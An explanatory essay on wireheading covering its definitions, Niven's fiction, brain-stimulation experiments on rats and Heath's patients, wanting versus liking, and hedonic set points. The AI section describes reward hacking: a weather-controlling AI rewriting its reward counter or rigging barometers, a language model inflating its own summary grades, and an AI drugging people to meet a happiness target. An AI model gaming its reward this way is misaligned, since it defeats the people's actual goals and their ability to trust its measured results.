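# Wireheading as a Future for Humanity: What It Means and Why Most People Reject It

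## What does "wireheading" mean?

Wireheading means producing happiness or reward directly in a mind, independently of the events that would normally cause it. For example, suppose a mathematician has spent twenty years on a proof and got nowhere. A surgeon then implants a device in her brain that makes her feel the pride she would have felt on finishing, along with the conviction that the twenty years were worth it. The proof is no further along, but the feeling does not fade, and she stops working because it seems to her that there is nothing left to do.

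The word also refers to a possible future in which all humans, or their successors, live like the mathematician. Many people find that prospect repellent, but some philosophers think this reaction is mistaken.

AISafety.info, a site that explains AI safety to newcomers, illustrates wireheading with an imaginary counter in a person's head that determines how satisfied she is with her situation. Normally the counter goes up when she gets closer to her goals. In wireheading, something pushes the counter up directly, without bringing her any closer to them.

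### Taking the definition apart

Wireheading can mean artificially producing pleasure or reward, where reward in the technical sense is whatever a brain or a learning system treats as a reason to repeat what it has just done. The two usually occur together, so everyday speech rarely separates them. But the brain produces the urge to obtain something (wanting) and the pleasure of having it (liking) by partly separate mechanisms, so a device could in principle leave someone desperate for more stimulation but no happier. GreaterWrong's *Wireheading*, an encyclopedia entry written by members of the forum LessWrong, concedes that most forms proposed so far may do only this, but finds no reason why a form that brings real pleasure should be impossible. Tomasik's essay *How likely is wireheading* (2014) defines the term as the faking of reward signals, which covers both craving and pleasure.

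The mathematician's device gives her a sense of achievement. A plain pleasant glow isn't about anything, so it can't be mistaken, but feeling a sense of achievement involves thinking she has succeeded, and she hasn't. The device therefore gives her a false belief, or something close to one, along with the good feeling. Someone who objects to wireheading because it deceives people has a strong objection to this device, but hardly any to one that makes her feel warm and contented about nothing in particular.

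The word "normally" matters in the phrase "apart from the events in the world that would normally cause it", because the current in an electrode is also an event in the world. A feeling of success usually comes at the end of a chain: something happens, the person perceives it, her brain weighs it against what she cares about, and the result sets off the feeling. Interference can happen at any link. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* (Gao, 2022) sorts the possibilities for AI systems and adds human parallels. Virtual reality tampers with the inputs, as would a forged letter from a journal accepting the mathematician's proof. Meditation is Gao's example of changing the reward function, which determines what sets off the feeling. A therapist might do something similar by teaching the mathematician to be as proud of an honest day's work as of a theorem, though she would still have to do the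 work. Dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate the brain chemical dopamine, tamper with the signal itself. Gao uses "wireheading" only for this last kind of interference, which fits the word "directly" in the definition.

Wireheading does not have to be permanent, so even ten minutes of current counts. A wirehead, however, is a being that lives in this state permanently or nearly so. Ten minutes of wireheading does not make someone a wirehead, much as one evening's drinking does not make someone an alcoholic. A person who comes back after ten minutes can compare the state with ordinary life and decide whether to return to it, while a wirehead may never again be able to compare them.

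Consent is no part of the definition either. A person might ask for the electrode or wake up with it already in place.

### The word and its history

Larry Niven, an American science-fiction writer, built a detective novella around the idea in 1969. *Galaxy* magazine printed it that January as "The Organleggers", and later editions are titled "Death by Ecstasy" (SFF Remembrance, *Novella Review*, 2025). In the story, set in 2123, police open a flat in Los Angeles and find a former asteroid miner, Owen Jennison, starved to death in an armchair with a grin on his face. A cord runs from the wall socket to a black cylinder sticking out of the top of his head. Niven calls the cylinder a droud, "a current addict's transformer", in the opening chapter, which is reproduced on AbeBooks' *Death by Ecstasy* page. People in this world mostly blame current addicts for their own condition, since nobody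 gets a droud without knowing what it will do. Jennison's friend, the detective Gil Hamilton, cannot believe that he chose to die this way, and later learns that somebody wanted him dead.

Niven had real science to draw on: in the 1950s, experimenters had let rats press a lever to stimulate their own brains.

Reference works usually credit the 1969 story with coining "wirehead", but the word may have come a few years later. In a Straight Dope message board thread, *Origin of "Wirehead"?*, a reader who browsed through a copy reported finding only "current addiction" there and "wirehead" in "The Defenseless Dead", a Gil Hamilton story from 1973. Another contributor traces the word to William Burroughs's *Naked Lunch* (1959) but gives no page. Forum posts are weak evidence, and the reader only browsed, but it seems safe to say that the 1969 story established the image and that Niven was using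 the word by 1973. Programmers later borrowed it for people who tinker with hardware and networks. The Jargon File, a glossary of hacker slang, records this sense, which has nothing to do with pleasure.

GreaterWrong also gives an expanded sense of the word, which covers any method of producing "counterfeit utility" by pursuing a good feeling directly while failing to realize what people value. ("Utility" here is the economist's word for how much someone values an outcome.) Its examples are cocaine, heroin, cigarettes and gambling. This sense requires neither wires nor direct action on the brain, since a slot machine affects a gambler through the eyes and ears.

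This wider sense is useful in conversation but causes problems in an argument. Calling a feeling counterfeit assumes that the real good is something else, and most of the disagreement is about whether that is true. Someone who believes that only pleasure is good in itself would say that no pleasure is counterfeit. The narrow definition concerns only how the feeling is produced, so people on both sides can agree that the mathematician is wireheading and still disagree about whether anything has gone wrong.

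### Borderline cases

A drug high is a clear example of wireheading. Cocaine acts on the brain's reward system without anything good having happened to the user. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) lists it with amphetamines, opioids and nicotine as an addictive drug that stimulates the reward centres, and gives "wireheading" as a common name for this sort of corruption. A high is therefore wireheading for as long as it lasts, but the user is not yet a wirehead, because the drug wears off and they return to their ordinary circumstances, which are often worse than before.

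A painkiller also works without improving the situation, since it stops a toothache but leaves the tooth rotten. Yet hardly anyone would call this wireheading, and the natural explanation is that the tablet removes pain rather than supplying happiness. Opioids can do both, so the same pill may be medicine for one person and wireheading for another. And if all feeling lies on a single scale, a rise from minus five to zero is as large as a rise from zero to plus five, so it is not obvious why only a drug that produces the second should count as wireheading. A stronger reason to exclude the painkiller is that once the ache has gone, the patient's mood is free to depend on how her day goes.

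For the same reason, taking an antidepressant isn't wireheading, even though the drug is meant to change mood and not only to remove a pain. Severe depression often breaks the link between events and feelings, so that even a promotion or a visit from one's children brings no relief. A drug that works lets such events affect mood again. If anything, the illness resembles wireheading more than the treatment does, since the misery is disconnected from events. A pill that left its taker equally serene at a wedding and at a funeral would be wireheading, even if a doctor had prescribed it.

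Some people are born cheerful. They have a high hedonic set point, which is psychologists' term for the level of mood to which a person tends to return after good or bad events. A cheerful woman's mood still drops when a friend falls ill and rises when the friend recovers, but it varies around a higher level. Her extra happiness is rather like a wirehead's only in that she did nothing to earn it and no event explains it. If a gene therapist had arranged the same temperament before her birth, it would be strange to call her a wirehead for that reason, because only the origin of her temperament would differ, not her mental life.

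This case requires choosing between two readings of "normally cause". The phrase could refer to what originally set the level of a feeling, or to whether the feeling still responds to what happens. Only responsiveness separates the cheerful woman from the mathematician, who would go on feeling triumphant if a colleague showed her that the theorem was false. If responsiveness is the test, then engineering people to be more cheerful is not in itself wireheading, and an argument against wireheads does not automatically count against such engineering. Responsiveness comes in degrees, however. A woman whose mood drops very slightly at her brother's death is responsive in a sense, but worryingly little.

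Video games also produce a feeling of triumph, though the player achieves nothing outside the game. He gets the feeling in the ordinary way, by failing a level, practising and then beating it, and he is right to think he has beaten it. On the narrow definition, then, he is not wireheading. Whether he is wireheading in the wider sense depends on what he wanted. Someone who likes hard games has got what he wanted, but someone who plays to feel competent while his business collapses may be using the score as a substitute. Armstrong (2019) makes the corresponding point about machines in *Defining AI wireheading*: an agent that gets a high score by odd means is not wireheading if a high score really was the goal.

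The hardest case to classify is a lifetime in a convincing simulation, such as the philosopher Robert Nozick's famous "experience machine". The person's brain works normally but receives false evidence, so Gao classes virtual reality as tampering with inputs. Hibbard describes an equivalent for artificial agents, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's "delusion box", which an agent may find in its environment and use to alter its own observations and rewards. Strictly speaking, then, a simulated life is closely related to wireheading but not an example of it.

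How close life in a simulation comes to wireheading depends on the software. Suppose a mathematician works in a simulated study where her arguments can fail, and usually do. If she finds a valid proof there, it is still valid, and her triumph rests on something true even though the desk and the window are fake. Now suppose the program makes whatever she scribbles look valid to her and has a simulated committee hand her a prize. Her happiness no longer depends on anything she does. This simulation does slowly and expensively what a brain electrode does at once, so it seems pedantic not to call it wireheading.

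### Two uses in writing on AI

Writers on artificial intelligence apply the word both to machines and to people, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

When the wirehead is a machine, the reward is a number, and the machine doesn't need to feel anything. A system that learns by reinforcement receives this number after it acts, and training adjusts the system to get more of it. Armstrong imagines a weather-controlling AI with the task of raising air pressure. The AI is wireheading if it rewrites its internal reward counter, takes over the world's barometers and sets them to read high, or builds a little dome around each barometer and pumps in air, because it is manipulating a narrow channel meant to measure the goal instead of pursuing the goal. Filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide would be a disaster but not wireheading, because the AI would be changing the whole atmosphere,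 which is what its designers wanted to measure. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) gives a small working example. Africa and Ting trained a language model with eight billion parameters to summarize news articles and grade its own summaries, and they used the grade as the reward. The grades climbed to about 0.95 out of 1 while the measured quality of the summaries stayed near 0.05. When an outside score supplied the reward instead, quality was about 0.20. Part of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, since models overrated their work on this task by roughly 0.55 even when the grade had no effect on reward, compared with 0.92 when it did.

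Scenarios in which people become wireheads usually begin with a badly chosen instruction. Somebody tells a powerful AI system to make humans happy, and the easiest way to comply is to act directly on their brains. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a system that manipulates the biological mechanisms behind happiness and succeeds by every neurochemical measure its makers specified. AISafety.info suggests that such a system might dose everyone with heroin. GreaterWrong describes a whole civilization "blissing out" while robots feed and maintain it, with no art, love or scientific discovery. This human sense of wireheading is the one that bears on the future of humanity, and it could also come about because people ask for it.

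Arguments about wireheading in machines do not apply directly to people, because Armstrong defines wireheading relative to an agent's goal, and a person's goal is harder to identify. The weather machine's goal is clear enough, because engineers installed its barometers to measure air pressure. Nobody designed human pleasure to measure anything. Natural selection shaped it by favouring ancestors whose pleasures led to surviving offspring, but if that made reproduction the real goal, every couple that uses contraception would be wireheading. A better candidate for the goal is whatever makes a life go well for the person who lives it, though people disagree about what that is.

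### What three theories of well-being imply

Philosophers usually sort the answers into three families.

Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. Knowledge, money and friends matter for the pleasure they bring. In the simplest form of the view, the value of a pleasure depends on its intensity and duration, so a wirehead who feels intense pleasure for a very long time has about as good a life as anyone could have. Other hedonists rank the pleasures of the mind above those of the body, and they might prefer the mathematician's induced pride to a featureless pleasure, though both are wireheading. All hedonists would object to a device that produces wanting without liking, because a wirehead who craves the stimulation but doesn't enjoy it gains nothing they value.

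On desire-satisfaction theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, and most of what people want is outside their own minds. The mathematician wanted a proof but has only the feeling of having one, so her desire is unsatisfied even though she will never notice. A person who wanted only bliss does very well as a wirehead. On the crudest version of the theory, so does someone whose device replaced all her desires with a craving for more current, which it then supplies. Desire theorists who find that conclusion absurd could, for example, count only the desires she would keep if she were fully informed, or only those she had before the operation. These two restrictions can lead to different conclusions about the same patient, because she might want the current if fully informed even if she never wanted it before the operation.

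Objective-list theorists think that some things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Typical lists include knowledge, friendship and achievement, and most include pleasure as well. A wirehead has a great deal of pleasure but almost none of the other goods, so these theories usually imply that her life is a poor one. But if the goods on the list can compensate for one another, enough pleasure might make up for everything missing, and theorists who want to rule this out have to explain why there is a limit to what pleasure can make up for. They also have to explain why a proof would still be good for the mathematician when she no longer wants it and feels no lack of any kind.

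## What did brain electrodes do to rats and people?

In 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner found that a rat will work to receive an electric current in its brain. Most of what people believe about wireheads comes from that finding and from a few human patients, and some of it is wrong.

The discovery was an accident. Olds had just trained as a psychologist at Harvard and had little experience with brains, so he went to Montreal to work under Donald Hebb, who studied how the brain learns. Milner, a graduate student there, taught him to implant electrodes. They meant to stimulate a rat's midbrain. Norgren (2015) writes in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* that Olds was so clumsy with his first rat that the electrode ended up well forward of the target. An X-ray showed the mistake, but the rat died before they could recover its brain, so nobody knows exactly what he hit.

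Olds let the rat wander and used a hand-held button to give it shocks, each lasting a quarter of a second according to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir of him (2024). The rat kept returning to where it had last been shocked. In a 1956 article, excerpted on HedWeb's *James Olds* page, Olds recalled that he first thought the rat was curious. The next day he found that he could lead it to almost any spot in a box by giving it a small shock for each step in the right direction. He then kept it without food for 24 hours and put it on a T-shaped runway with mash at the end of each arm and a shock halfway down the right one. The rat learned to go to the halfway point and always stopped there instead of going on to the food.

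Other researchers had already stimulated the same regions without noticing such an effect. In 1936 Erna and Frederic Gibbs made cats purr by stimulating 3 of more than 400 sites, all 3 in the part of the brain where Olds later got his highest response rates from rats. Norgren's explanation is that the earlier researchers were physiologists with other interests, whereas Olds could recognize learning because he had written his dissertation on how rewards teach children.

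### The lever, the electrode and the current

To convince other psychologists, Olds and Milner needed a Skinner box, a cage in which an animal presses a lever for a reward. The laboratory didn't own one, so Milner built one. The first rat pressed the lever to stimulate its brain about once every five seconds. When Olds turned off the current after half an hour, the rat pressed about seven more times and then went to sleep.

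*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes the later equipment. A plastic holder screwed to the rat's skull carries a pair of silver wires, each a hundredth of an inch thick, that run deep into the brain. The wires are insulated except at the tips, so the current affects only nearby cells, up to half a millimetre away or somewhat more. When the rat steps on a pedal, it closes the circuit and receives between 5 and 100 microamperes of alternating current. The current stops after half a second even if the rat keeps its foot down, so the rat has to let go and press again to get more. Researchers could therefore measure how rewarding a site was by counting presses per hour.

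When a pedal delivered no current, rats stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, mostly because it lay in front of the only opening in the box, and five times an hour or less after that. When it sent current to a rewarding site in the brain, they pressed it at least 200 times in the first hour. With an electrode in one of the best sites, a rat searched the box eagerly after its first shock, found the pedal again, and within a minute or two was pressing it once or twice a second. Rats commonly pressed about 5,000 times an hour for current at the back of the hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the brain that helps to control hunger and thirst. One midbrain site produced 7,000 presses an hour, while sites at the front of the forebrain produced about 200. In an early survey of 76 electrodes, rats sought the current at 36 and avoided it at 11, and the other 29 had no effect on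 their behavior.

This was hard to reconcile with the prevailing theory in psychology at the time, that rewards work only by reducing an unpleasant drive, as food relieves hunger. Olds's rats stimulated their brains even when they were healthy and well fed, so the current was doing more than relieving discomfort.

The pedal pressing could still have been a kind of tic, a movement that the current set off and the rat could not help repeating. Olds tested this by making rats run a maze to reach the pedal. They made their first run each day before receiving any current that day, so the current could not have been setting off their movements. Yet their average time for that run fell from more than 100 seconds on the first day to 12 on the fourth. In another test, rats had to cross an electrified grid after every three stimulations to earn three more. They put up with more painful shocks to the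 feet than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would accept for a meal.

The rats remembered the current, hurried towards it and endured pain to get it, but they did not always want as much of it as possible. Purdue Fort Wayne's *Stein & Ray (1959) Figure 1* describes an experiment with two levers that each delivered a burst of current. One lever also made the next burst slightly stronger, and the other made it slightly weaker. Both rats in the record switched between the levers and kept the current within a fairly narrow range for hours.

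### Did the rats press until they died?

Olds let rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus press a lever to stimulate themselves for one or two days without a break, and they went on for as long as they physically could. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then carried on at the same rate. Olds did not report any rat ignoring its food and pressing the lever until it died, as happens in the popular version of the story. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, a region in the forebrain, stopped sooner. One pressed about 1,000 times a day whether it had access for an hour or the whole day, so it seems to have had enough.

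Later reviews also describe animals collapsing from exhaustion, which is very different from starving. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* reports that rats may press the lever for 24 hours or more until they collapse. It also recounts an unpublished story about macaques on an air-force base that would not let go of the control. The experimenter couldn't pull it from one monkey's grip, so a mechanic used the motor from an aeroplane's landing gear to do it.

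Rats did starve in an experiment by Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy (1965). They gave 14 rats food for only one hour a day and offered brain stimulation in that same hour, so pressing the stimulation lever left less time to eat. Of the ten rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, six spent most of the hour stimulating themselves, largely ignored the food and starved. The other four kept their weight, as did all four rats with septal electrodes. Electrode placement seems to explain the difference. In the six that starved, the tips were well inside the medial forebrain bundle, a thick cable of nerve fibres that runs through the hypothalamus, while in the four that ate they were further to the side.

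Spies (1965) also made hungry rats choose between food and brain stimulation, and they too mostly chose the current. But other experiments suggest that rats don't always prefer it. Morgan and Mogenson (1966) found that thirsty rats preferred a strong current to water but preferred water to a weak one. *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making* (McMurray, Conway and Roitman, 2017) reports that rats choosing freely between brain stimulation and sugar pellets either clearly preferred the sugar or had no preference.

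In the longest recorded session, described in *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation* (Valenstein and Beer, 1964), one rat could stimulate its brain whenever it liked for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 presses a minute over the whole period, or about 42,000 a day and 840,000 in all, and had shown no sign of stopping when the experimenters ended the session. That rate still left time for other activities. At the 5,000 presses an hour that Olds often recorded, a rat would reach the daily total in under nine hours. The rat must have drunk, since no rat survives 20 days without water, and it almost certainly ate, but the average doesn't show how much it slept.

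*Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* describes rats that had no lever and received current in the medial forebrain bundle around the clock for up to six weeks. They lost weight at first, stabilized within one to three weeks and then gained weight while the current was still on. This shows that the current itself isn't poisonous and doesn't always abolish appetite. The paper goes too far, though, in presenting the result as a refutation of the old idea that such stimulation overrides the need to eat. These rats got the current whether they ate or not, while Routtenberg and Lindy's rats lost stimulation every time they went to the food.

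The popular story is therefore half true. Some rats did starve themselves for brain stimulation, but only when the experimenters restricted both food and stimulation to the same hour. Whether a wireheaded person starved would similarly depend on whether someone had arranged for them to eat.

### Robert Heath's patients

In 1950, Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, began implanting electrodes in people, mostly patients from the back wards of a state mental hospital. He was especially interested in the septal region. In an interview with the journalists Judith Hooper and Dick Teresi, excerpted on HedWeb's *The Orgasmic Brain* page, he said that stimulating this region had stopped violent patients' attacks of rage and the pain of cancer and arthritis.

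In 1963, Heath and two colleagues, Bishop and Elder, published an experiment in *Science* that closely copied the rat studies. The subject, a 35-year-old man with schizophrenia, had electrodes in eight parts of his brain and a lever to press. In *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”*, Koivuniemi and Otto (2014) point out that the report never mentions his consent and use the case as their clear example of mind control.

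The man pressed steadily, as the rats had. But when the experimenters turned the current off, he kept pressing at the same rate, for as many as 2,000 presses, until they told him to stop. Another time, they brought in an attractive tray of food when he had not eaten for seven hours. He glanced at it repeatedly but kept pressing, even after they turned the current off. When they told him to stop, he ate heartily. He said later that he had known he could stop to eat.

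Olds's first lever-pressing rat gave up after about seven presses without current, but the man's pressing had almost nothing to do with the current. He was a psychiatric patient, and the likeliest explanation is that he was doing what he thought the doctors wanted. High press counts are therefore not a reliable sign of bliss. In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), Heath himself concluded from two other patients that people will stimulate their brains at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

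One of his patients had narcolepsy, an illness that makes people fall asleep suddenly during the day. For 17 weeks he carried a small stimulator with buttons for different brain sites and a counter that recorded his choices. According to HedWeb's *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*, he used the septal button most. He said it made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he could never reach one and often felt impatient and anxious. The button also relieved his narcolepsy, so he had a medical reason to press it. His description fits someone who presses again because the last press was not quite enough, though he also described some pleasure.

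Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* describes Heath's most notorious subject, known as B-19. He was a 24-year-old gay man with a history of epilepsy, depression and drug abuse, and he was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part. Heath hoped that septal stimulation would make him heterosexual. When B-19 controlled the button, he pressed it 1,200 times in three hours, and on other occasions 1,500 and 900 times. He protested whenever the staff took it away. He reported pleasure, alertness, warmth towards other people and sexual arousal. *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) also lists euphoria, relaxation and confidence.

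B-19's account is the best human evidence that an electrode can produce liking as well as wanting, because he described more than an urge. But the evidence is weak, since Heath wanted the treatment to work and B-19 had good reason to please him. Elliot Valenstein, who had kept a rat pressing for 20 days, later accused Heath of working without controls and "reading what he wanted into the data". Even if the reported count is accurate, B-19's 1,200 presses in three hours average one every nine seconds, far below the rate of Olds's fastest rats.

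Not all of Heath's patients were so eager. He gave some of them stimulators to wear on their belts, and he told Hooper and Teresi that people don't stimulate themselves constantly as long as they are feeling good. He said the current had a large effect only when they were depressed.

### A woman who asked for help

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (1986), by Russell Portenoy and colleagues, describes a 48-year-old patient with chronic pain. To control the pain, she had an electrode in the right side of her thalamus, which relays sensations to the rest of the brain. The stimulation also gave her erotic sensations, and she began to use it compulsively.

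Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes details of the case. At her worst, the patient stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and personal hygiene. She developed a chronic ulcer on her fingertip from turning the dial, and she often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. In the last two years of self-stimulation, she had frequent anxiety attacks, felt detached from herself, at times drank water compulsively, and did almost nothing else. Portenoy and colleagues concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation.

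At times she begged others to limit her access to the stimulator. Each time, after a short break, she demanded it back.

That detail is more informative than the number of hours she used the device. She evidently enjoyed something about it, at least at first, but while she was still using it she judged that it was bad for her, and she couldn't resist the urge to continue. A rat might also prefer to have no lever, but it can't tell the experimenter.

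However, she was only one patient, she already had severe pain, and her surgeons had placed the electrode to treat it. Her case shows that people can stimulate themselves compulsively, but it provides little evidence of how common this would be.

### Wanting and liking

Until the late 1980s, most neuroscientists would have explained all this by saying that stimulating the right sites releases dopamine, that the brain uses dopamine to produce pleasure, and that animals press levers because pressing feels good. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, believed this too. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes how his own experiments changed his mind.

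To test the idea, Berridge needed to measure pleasure separately from the effort an animal makes to get something. Effort is easy to measure by counting lever presses, timing runs or weighing the food eaten. To measure pleasure, he and his colleagues used facial reactions to taste. A newborn baby relaxes, licks its lips and moves its tongue rhythmically when it tastes something sweet, and gapes and shakes its head when it tastes something bitter. Apes and rats react in much the same way. An experimenter can put a little sugar solution directly into a rat's mouth, so that the rat makes no effort to get it, and film the reaction.

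Losing dopamine stops rats from wanting rewards but not from liking them, which is evidence that dopamine does not produce pleasure. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain. Left to themselves, these rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward. But when sugar was placed in their mouths, they licked their lips exactly as normal rats do, and they could even learn to dislike a sweet taste they had previously liked.

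*Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* describes how Berridge and Valenstein also tried the reverse, using an electrode to stimulate the side of the hypothalamus, near the sites that rats press hardest to stimulate. The rats ate more than four times as much as usual but did not enjoy the food more. Sugar produced no more lip-licking than before, and if anything the rats showed slightly more disgust at it.

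Liking seems to depend more on opioids, which the brain makes and which are related to morphine. The nucleus accumbens, a cluster of cells in the forebrain, receives dopamine but also has opioid receptors. *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss* reports that rats show more signs of pleasure at tastes when experimenters inject a little morphine there. Berridge locates liking in a number of small "hedonic hotspots" scattered through the brain, which work together and are fairly fragile. The wanting system is larger and more robust, so a wire placed in roughly the right area is more likely to stimulate wanting than liking.

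Human experiments, in which people can report what they feel, fit the same pattern. The drug L-DOPA causes surges of dopamine, but ordinary people who take it do not rate their pleasure any higher. After a dose of L-DOPA or amphetamine, the size of a person's dopamine surge closely tracks how much more of the drug they say they want, but only weakly tracks how much they say they like it. Drugs that block dopamine make people want cocaine, heroin or food less without reducing how much they like it.

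Newer drugs for Parkinson's disease act directly on dopamine receptors, and at least 15 per cent of the people who take them develop compulsions, for example to gamble, shop or have sex. These patients do not seem to enjoy the activities more than they used to. The urges usually fade when doctors reduce the dose.

In another experiment that Robinson and Berridge discuss, cocaine users could press two buttons. One delivered salt water and the other a dose of cocaine too low for them to feel. The users said that both buttons were worthless and often insisted that they had tried them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. So people can work for something without enjoying it or knowing that they are working for it.

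Some questionnaires are designed to measure wanting and liking separately in everyday life. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* (Rømer Thomsen, Whybrow and Kringelbach, 2015) describes one that asks people how much they look forward to things and, separately, how much they enjoy them while they last. Another asks compulsive Parkinson's patients whether they get more enjoyment from gambling or from eating a favourite food. These tools are new, few people have checked their reliability, and they depend on introspection, which people are not especially good at.

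### Did the stimulation feel good?

The experiments don't rule out that Olds's rats felt pleasure. Berridge and Valenstein measured whether the current made *sugar* more pleasant, and a current could feel wonderful without changing the taste of sugar, as good news can make someone happy without improving her coffee. Lip-licking is also only a reaction, and rats can't report what they feel. Berridge puts "liking" in quotation marks when he means the measurable reaction rather than the conscious feeling. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux goes further and argues that science cannot find out whether animals have conscious emotions. The rats wanted the current very much, but nobody knows how it felt to them.

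We know a little more about what people felt, and it varied from case to case. B-19 reported pleasure and goodwill. The man with narcolepsy felt good but frustrated, and Portenoy's patient had erotic sensations together with anxiety. Koivuniemi and Otto quote a report on a patient with epilepsy whom José Delgado and two colleagues stimulated in the caudate nucleus, a structure near the centre of the brain. The man was normally reserved and worried about his illness. Within half a minute of the stimulation he was chatting, joking and singing flamenco while tapping the rhythm with his hand. His good mood wore off after about ten minutes, and the same thing happened in all three sessions. His behaviour suggests he was simply cheerful. Craving can't explain it, because he had no button to press.

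The electrodes reliably produced wanting but only sometimes produced liking. How often someone pressed a button was a poor guide to whether he liked the stimulation or only wanted it.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and essayist, brought this distinction into the debate about wireheading with "Are wireheads happy?" (2010). Wireheads get upset when someone removes the wire and will do almost anything to get it back, but craving explains this behaviour as well as joy does. Alexander does not count crisps among his favourite foods or think about them until he has eaten one, and then he badly wants the next, although it tastes no better. He had the opposite problem with a novel he was writing, because he loved every second of the work but could not make himself do it. If wanting and liking can differ this much in a healthy person, a wire could separate them completely. Someone might go to great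 trouble to find a surgeon willing to do the operation and end up with no happiness, only a very strong desire to keep the current on.

Economists often infer what people value from what they choose. Alexander concludes that if choices follow wanting, and wanting can grow without any increase in enjoyment, then choices are an unreliable guide to what makes people happy. For example, a man who neglects his family to work late and buy a new phone may enjoy his family more than the phone.

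This is a persuasive warning about the devices of the 1960s, although in the human reports "no happiness at all" looks like the worst case rather than the usual one. It is a much weaker argument against wireheading in general, as Jeff Kaufman, a programmer who blogs about ethics, pointed out in *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences* (2012). Heath and Olds hardly understood the brains they were stimulating. Kaufman thinks it is plausible that people will learn which sites produce which effects, and will then build a device that targets pleasure, or pleasure and desire together.

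The science supports Kaufman's main point. Liking has a physical basis, and morphine in the right spot in the brain already increases it in rats. His proposal will be harder to carry out than he makes it sound, because the hotspots are small and several may have to work together. But these are engineering problems, and nobody has found a reason why it should be impossible.

His two options would lead to very different lives. A device that produced liking without wanting would create someone like the rats without dopamine, who enjoyed sugar but never went to get it. She would be content while the current was on but would do nothing to keep it on, and might not even object if someone turned it off. Other people would have to feed her. A device that produced both liking and wanting would give her bliss and make her cling to it, so observers would struggle to tell her from a wirehead who craved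 the current without enjoying it. They could distinguish the two only by measuring liking, perhaps through an activity pattern in the hotspots.

### What this means for the objections

A device that acts on wanting will make its user want it whether or not it does her any good, so her refusal to give it up is no evidence that she was right to accept it. Portenoy's patient kept demanding her stimulator, and she also begged people to keep it from her. The cocaine users worked for a dose they thought was a placebo. Cases like these make it nearly worthless to defend wireheading on the grounds that no wirehead would ever ask to come back. The same doubt applies to a popular vote for wireheading if the voters have already tried it.

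B-19's doctors relied on his reports of how he felt, and anyone checking on a wirehead would rely on hers. If the device has altered the part of her brain that forms those reports, they are weaker evidence of how she feels. A civilization that tried to give its members pleasure could leave them with craving instead, possibly without anyone noticing.

The objection that wireheads would neglect themselves and others depends more on their surroundings than on the electrode. Routtenberg and Lindy's rats starved because they had to give up stimulation to eat, and Portenoy's patient neglected her family because she was busy operating the dial by hand. A wirehead with a permanent current and a competent nurse would not starve, but her family would be no better off unless they were wireheads too.

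Other objections don't depend on these experiments. Even if every rat in Olds's laboratory had been in ecstasy, the mathematician would still lack her proof, and objective-list theorists would still think a wirehead's life a bad one. Portenoy's patient, whom such critics sometimes cite as an example of what they fear, illustrates their point poorly. She was anxious, inactive and ashamed enough to ask for help, so a hedonist would also have wanted the stimulator switched off.

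## How could happiness be produced without its usual causes?

An electrode is only one way to make someone happy without giving her anything to be happy about. Drugs already do this for a few hours at a time. Genetic changes, simulated worlds or edits to a digital mind might do it for a lifetime, but nobody has achieved that yet. Most of these methods would have to overcome mood's tendency to drift back to where it was.

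### Why good moods fade

Someone who gets a promotion is usually delighted for a while and then about as happy as she was before. Psychologists call this the hedonic treadmill because she can keep improving her circumstances without becoming any happier. The level she returns to is her hedonic set point.

*Wireheading Done Right*, an essay from 2016 that tries to make the best case for permanent happiness, describes a mathematical model of this drift by Oravecz, Tuerlinckx and Vandekerckhove. They borrowed the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which physicists use for such things as a particle on a spring in a thick, jostling liquid. In its simplest form, the change in mood over a short time is

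*dX = k(m − X) dt + random noise*

where *X* is the person's present mood, *m* is her set point and *k* is how quickly she returns to it. Suppose her set point is 5 on a scale of 10 and good news lifts her to 8. If half the gap closes every week, she will be at about 6.5 after one week and 5.75 after two. The full model also tracks how energetic she feels and lets her set point shift with the time of day.

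In the equation, a method could change *X*, *k* or *m*. Raising *X* with one treat after another works against a pull back toward *m* that grows stronger as her mood rises. Lowering *k* would make her good moods last longer, but her bad moods would last longer too. Raising *m* would make her happier on average, and her mood could still rise and fall around the new level.

Drugs push *X* up, and they run into a further problem that the equation leaves out. The brain adjusts to them, roughly as follows:

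1. The drug raises the level of a chemical such as dopamine, or imitates one, and the user's mood rises.
2. The cells that receive the chemical become less sensitive to it, and circuits with the opposite effect become more active.
3. The next dose therefore does less, so the user needs more of the drug to feel the same. This is tolerance.
4. When the drug wears off, the adjustments are still there with nothing to offset them, and mood falls below the set point.
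5. The user takes another dose to escape the low, which strengthens the adjustments.

The low that follows a drug high is roughly the reverse of the high. According to *Wireheading Done Right*, too much of a calming drug leads to a long spell of mild anxiety, and too much of a stimulant leads to a long spell of mild depression.

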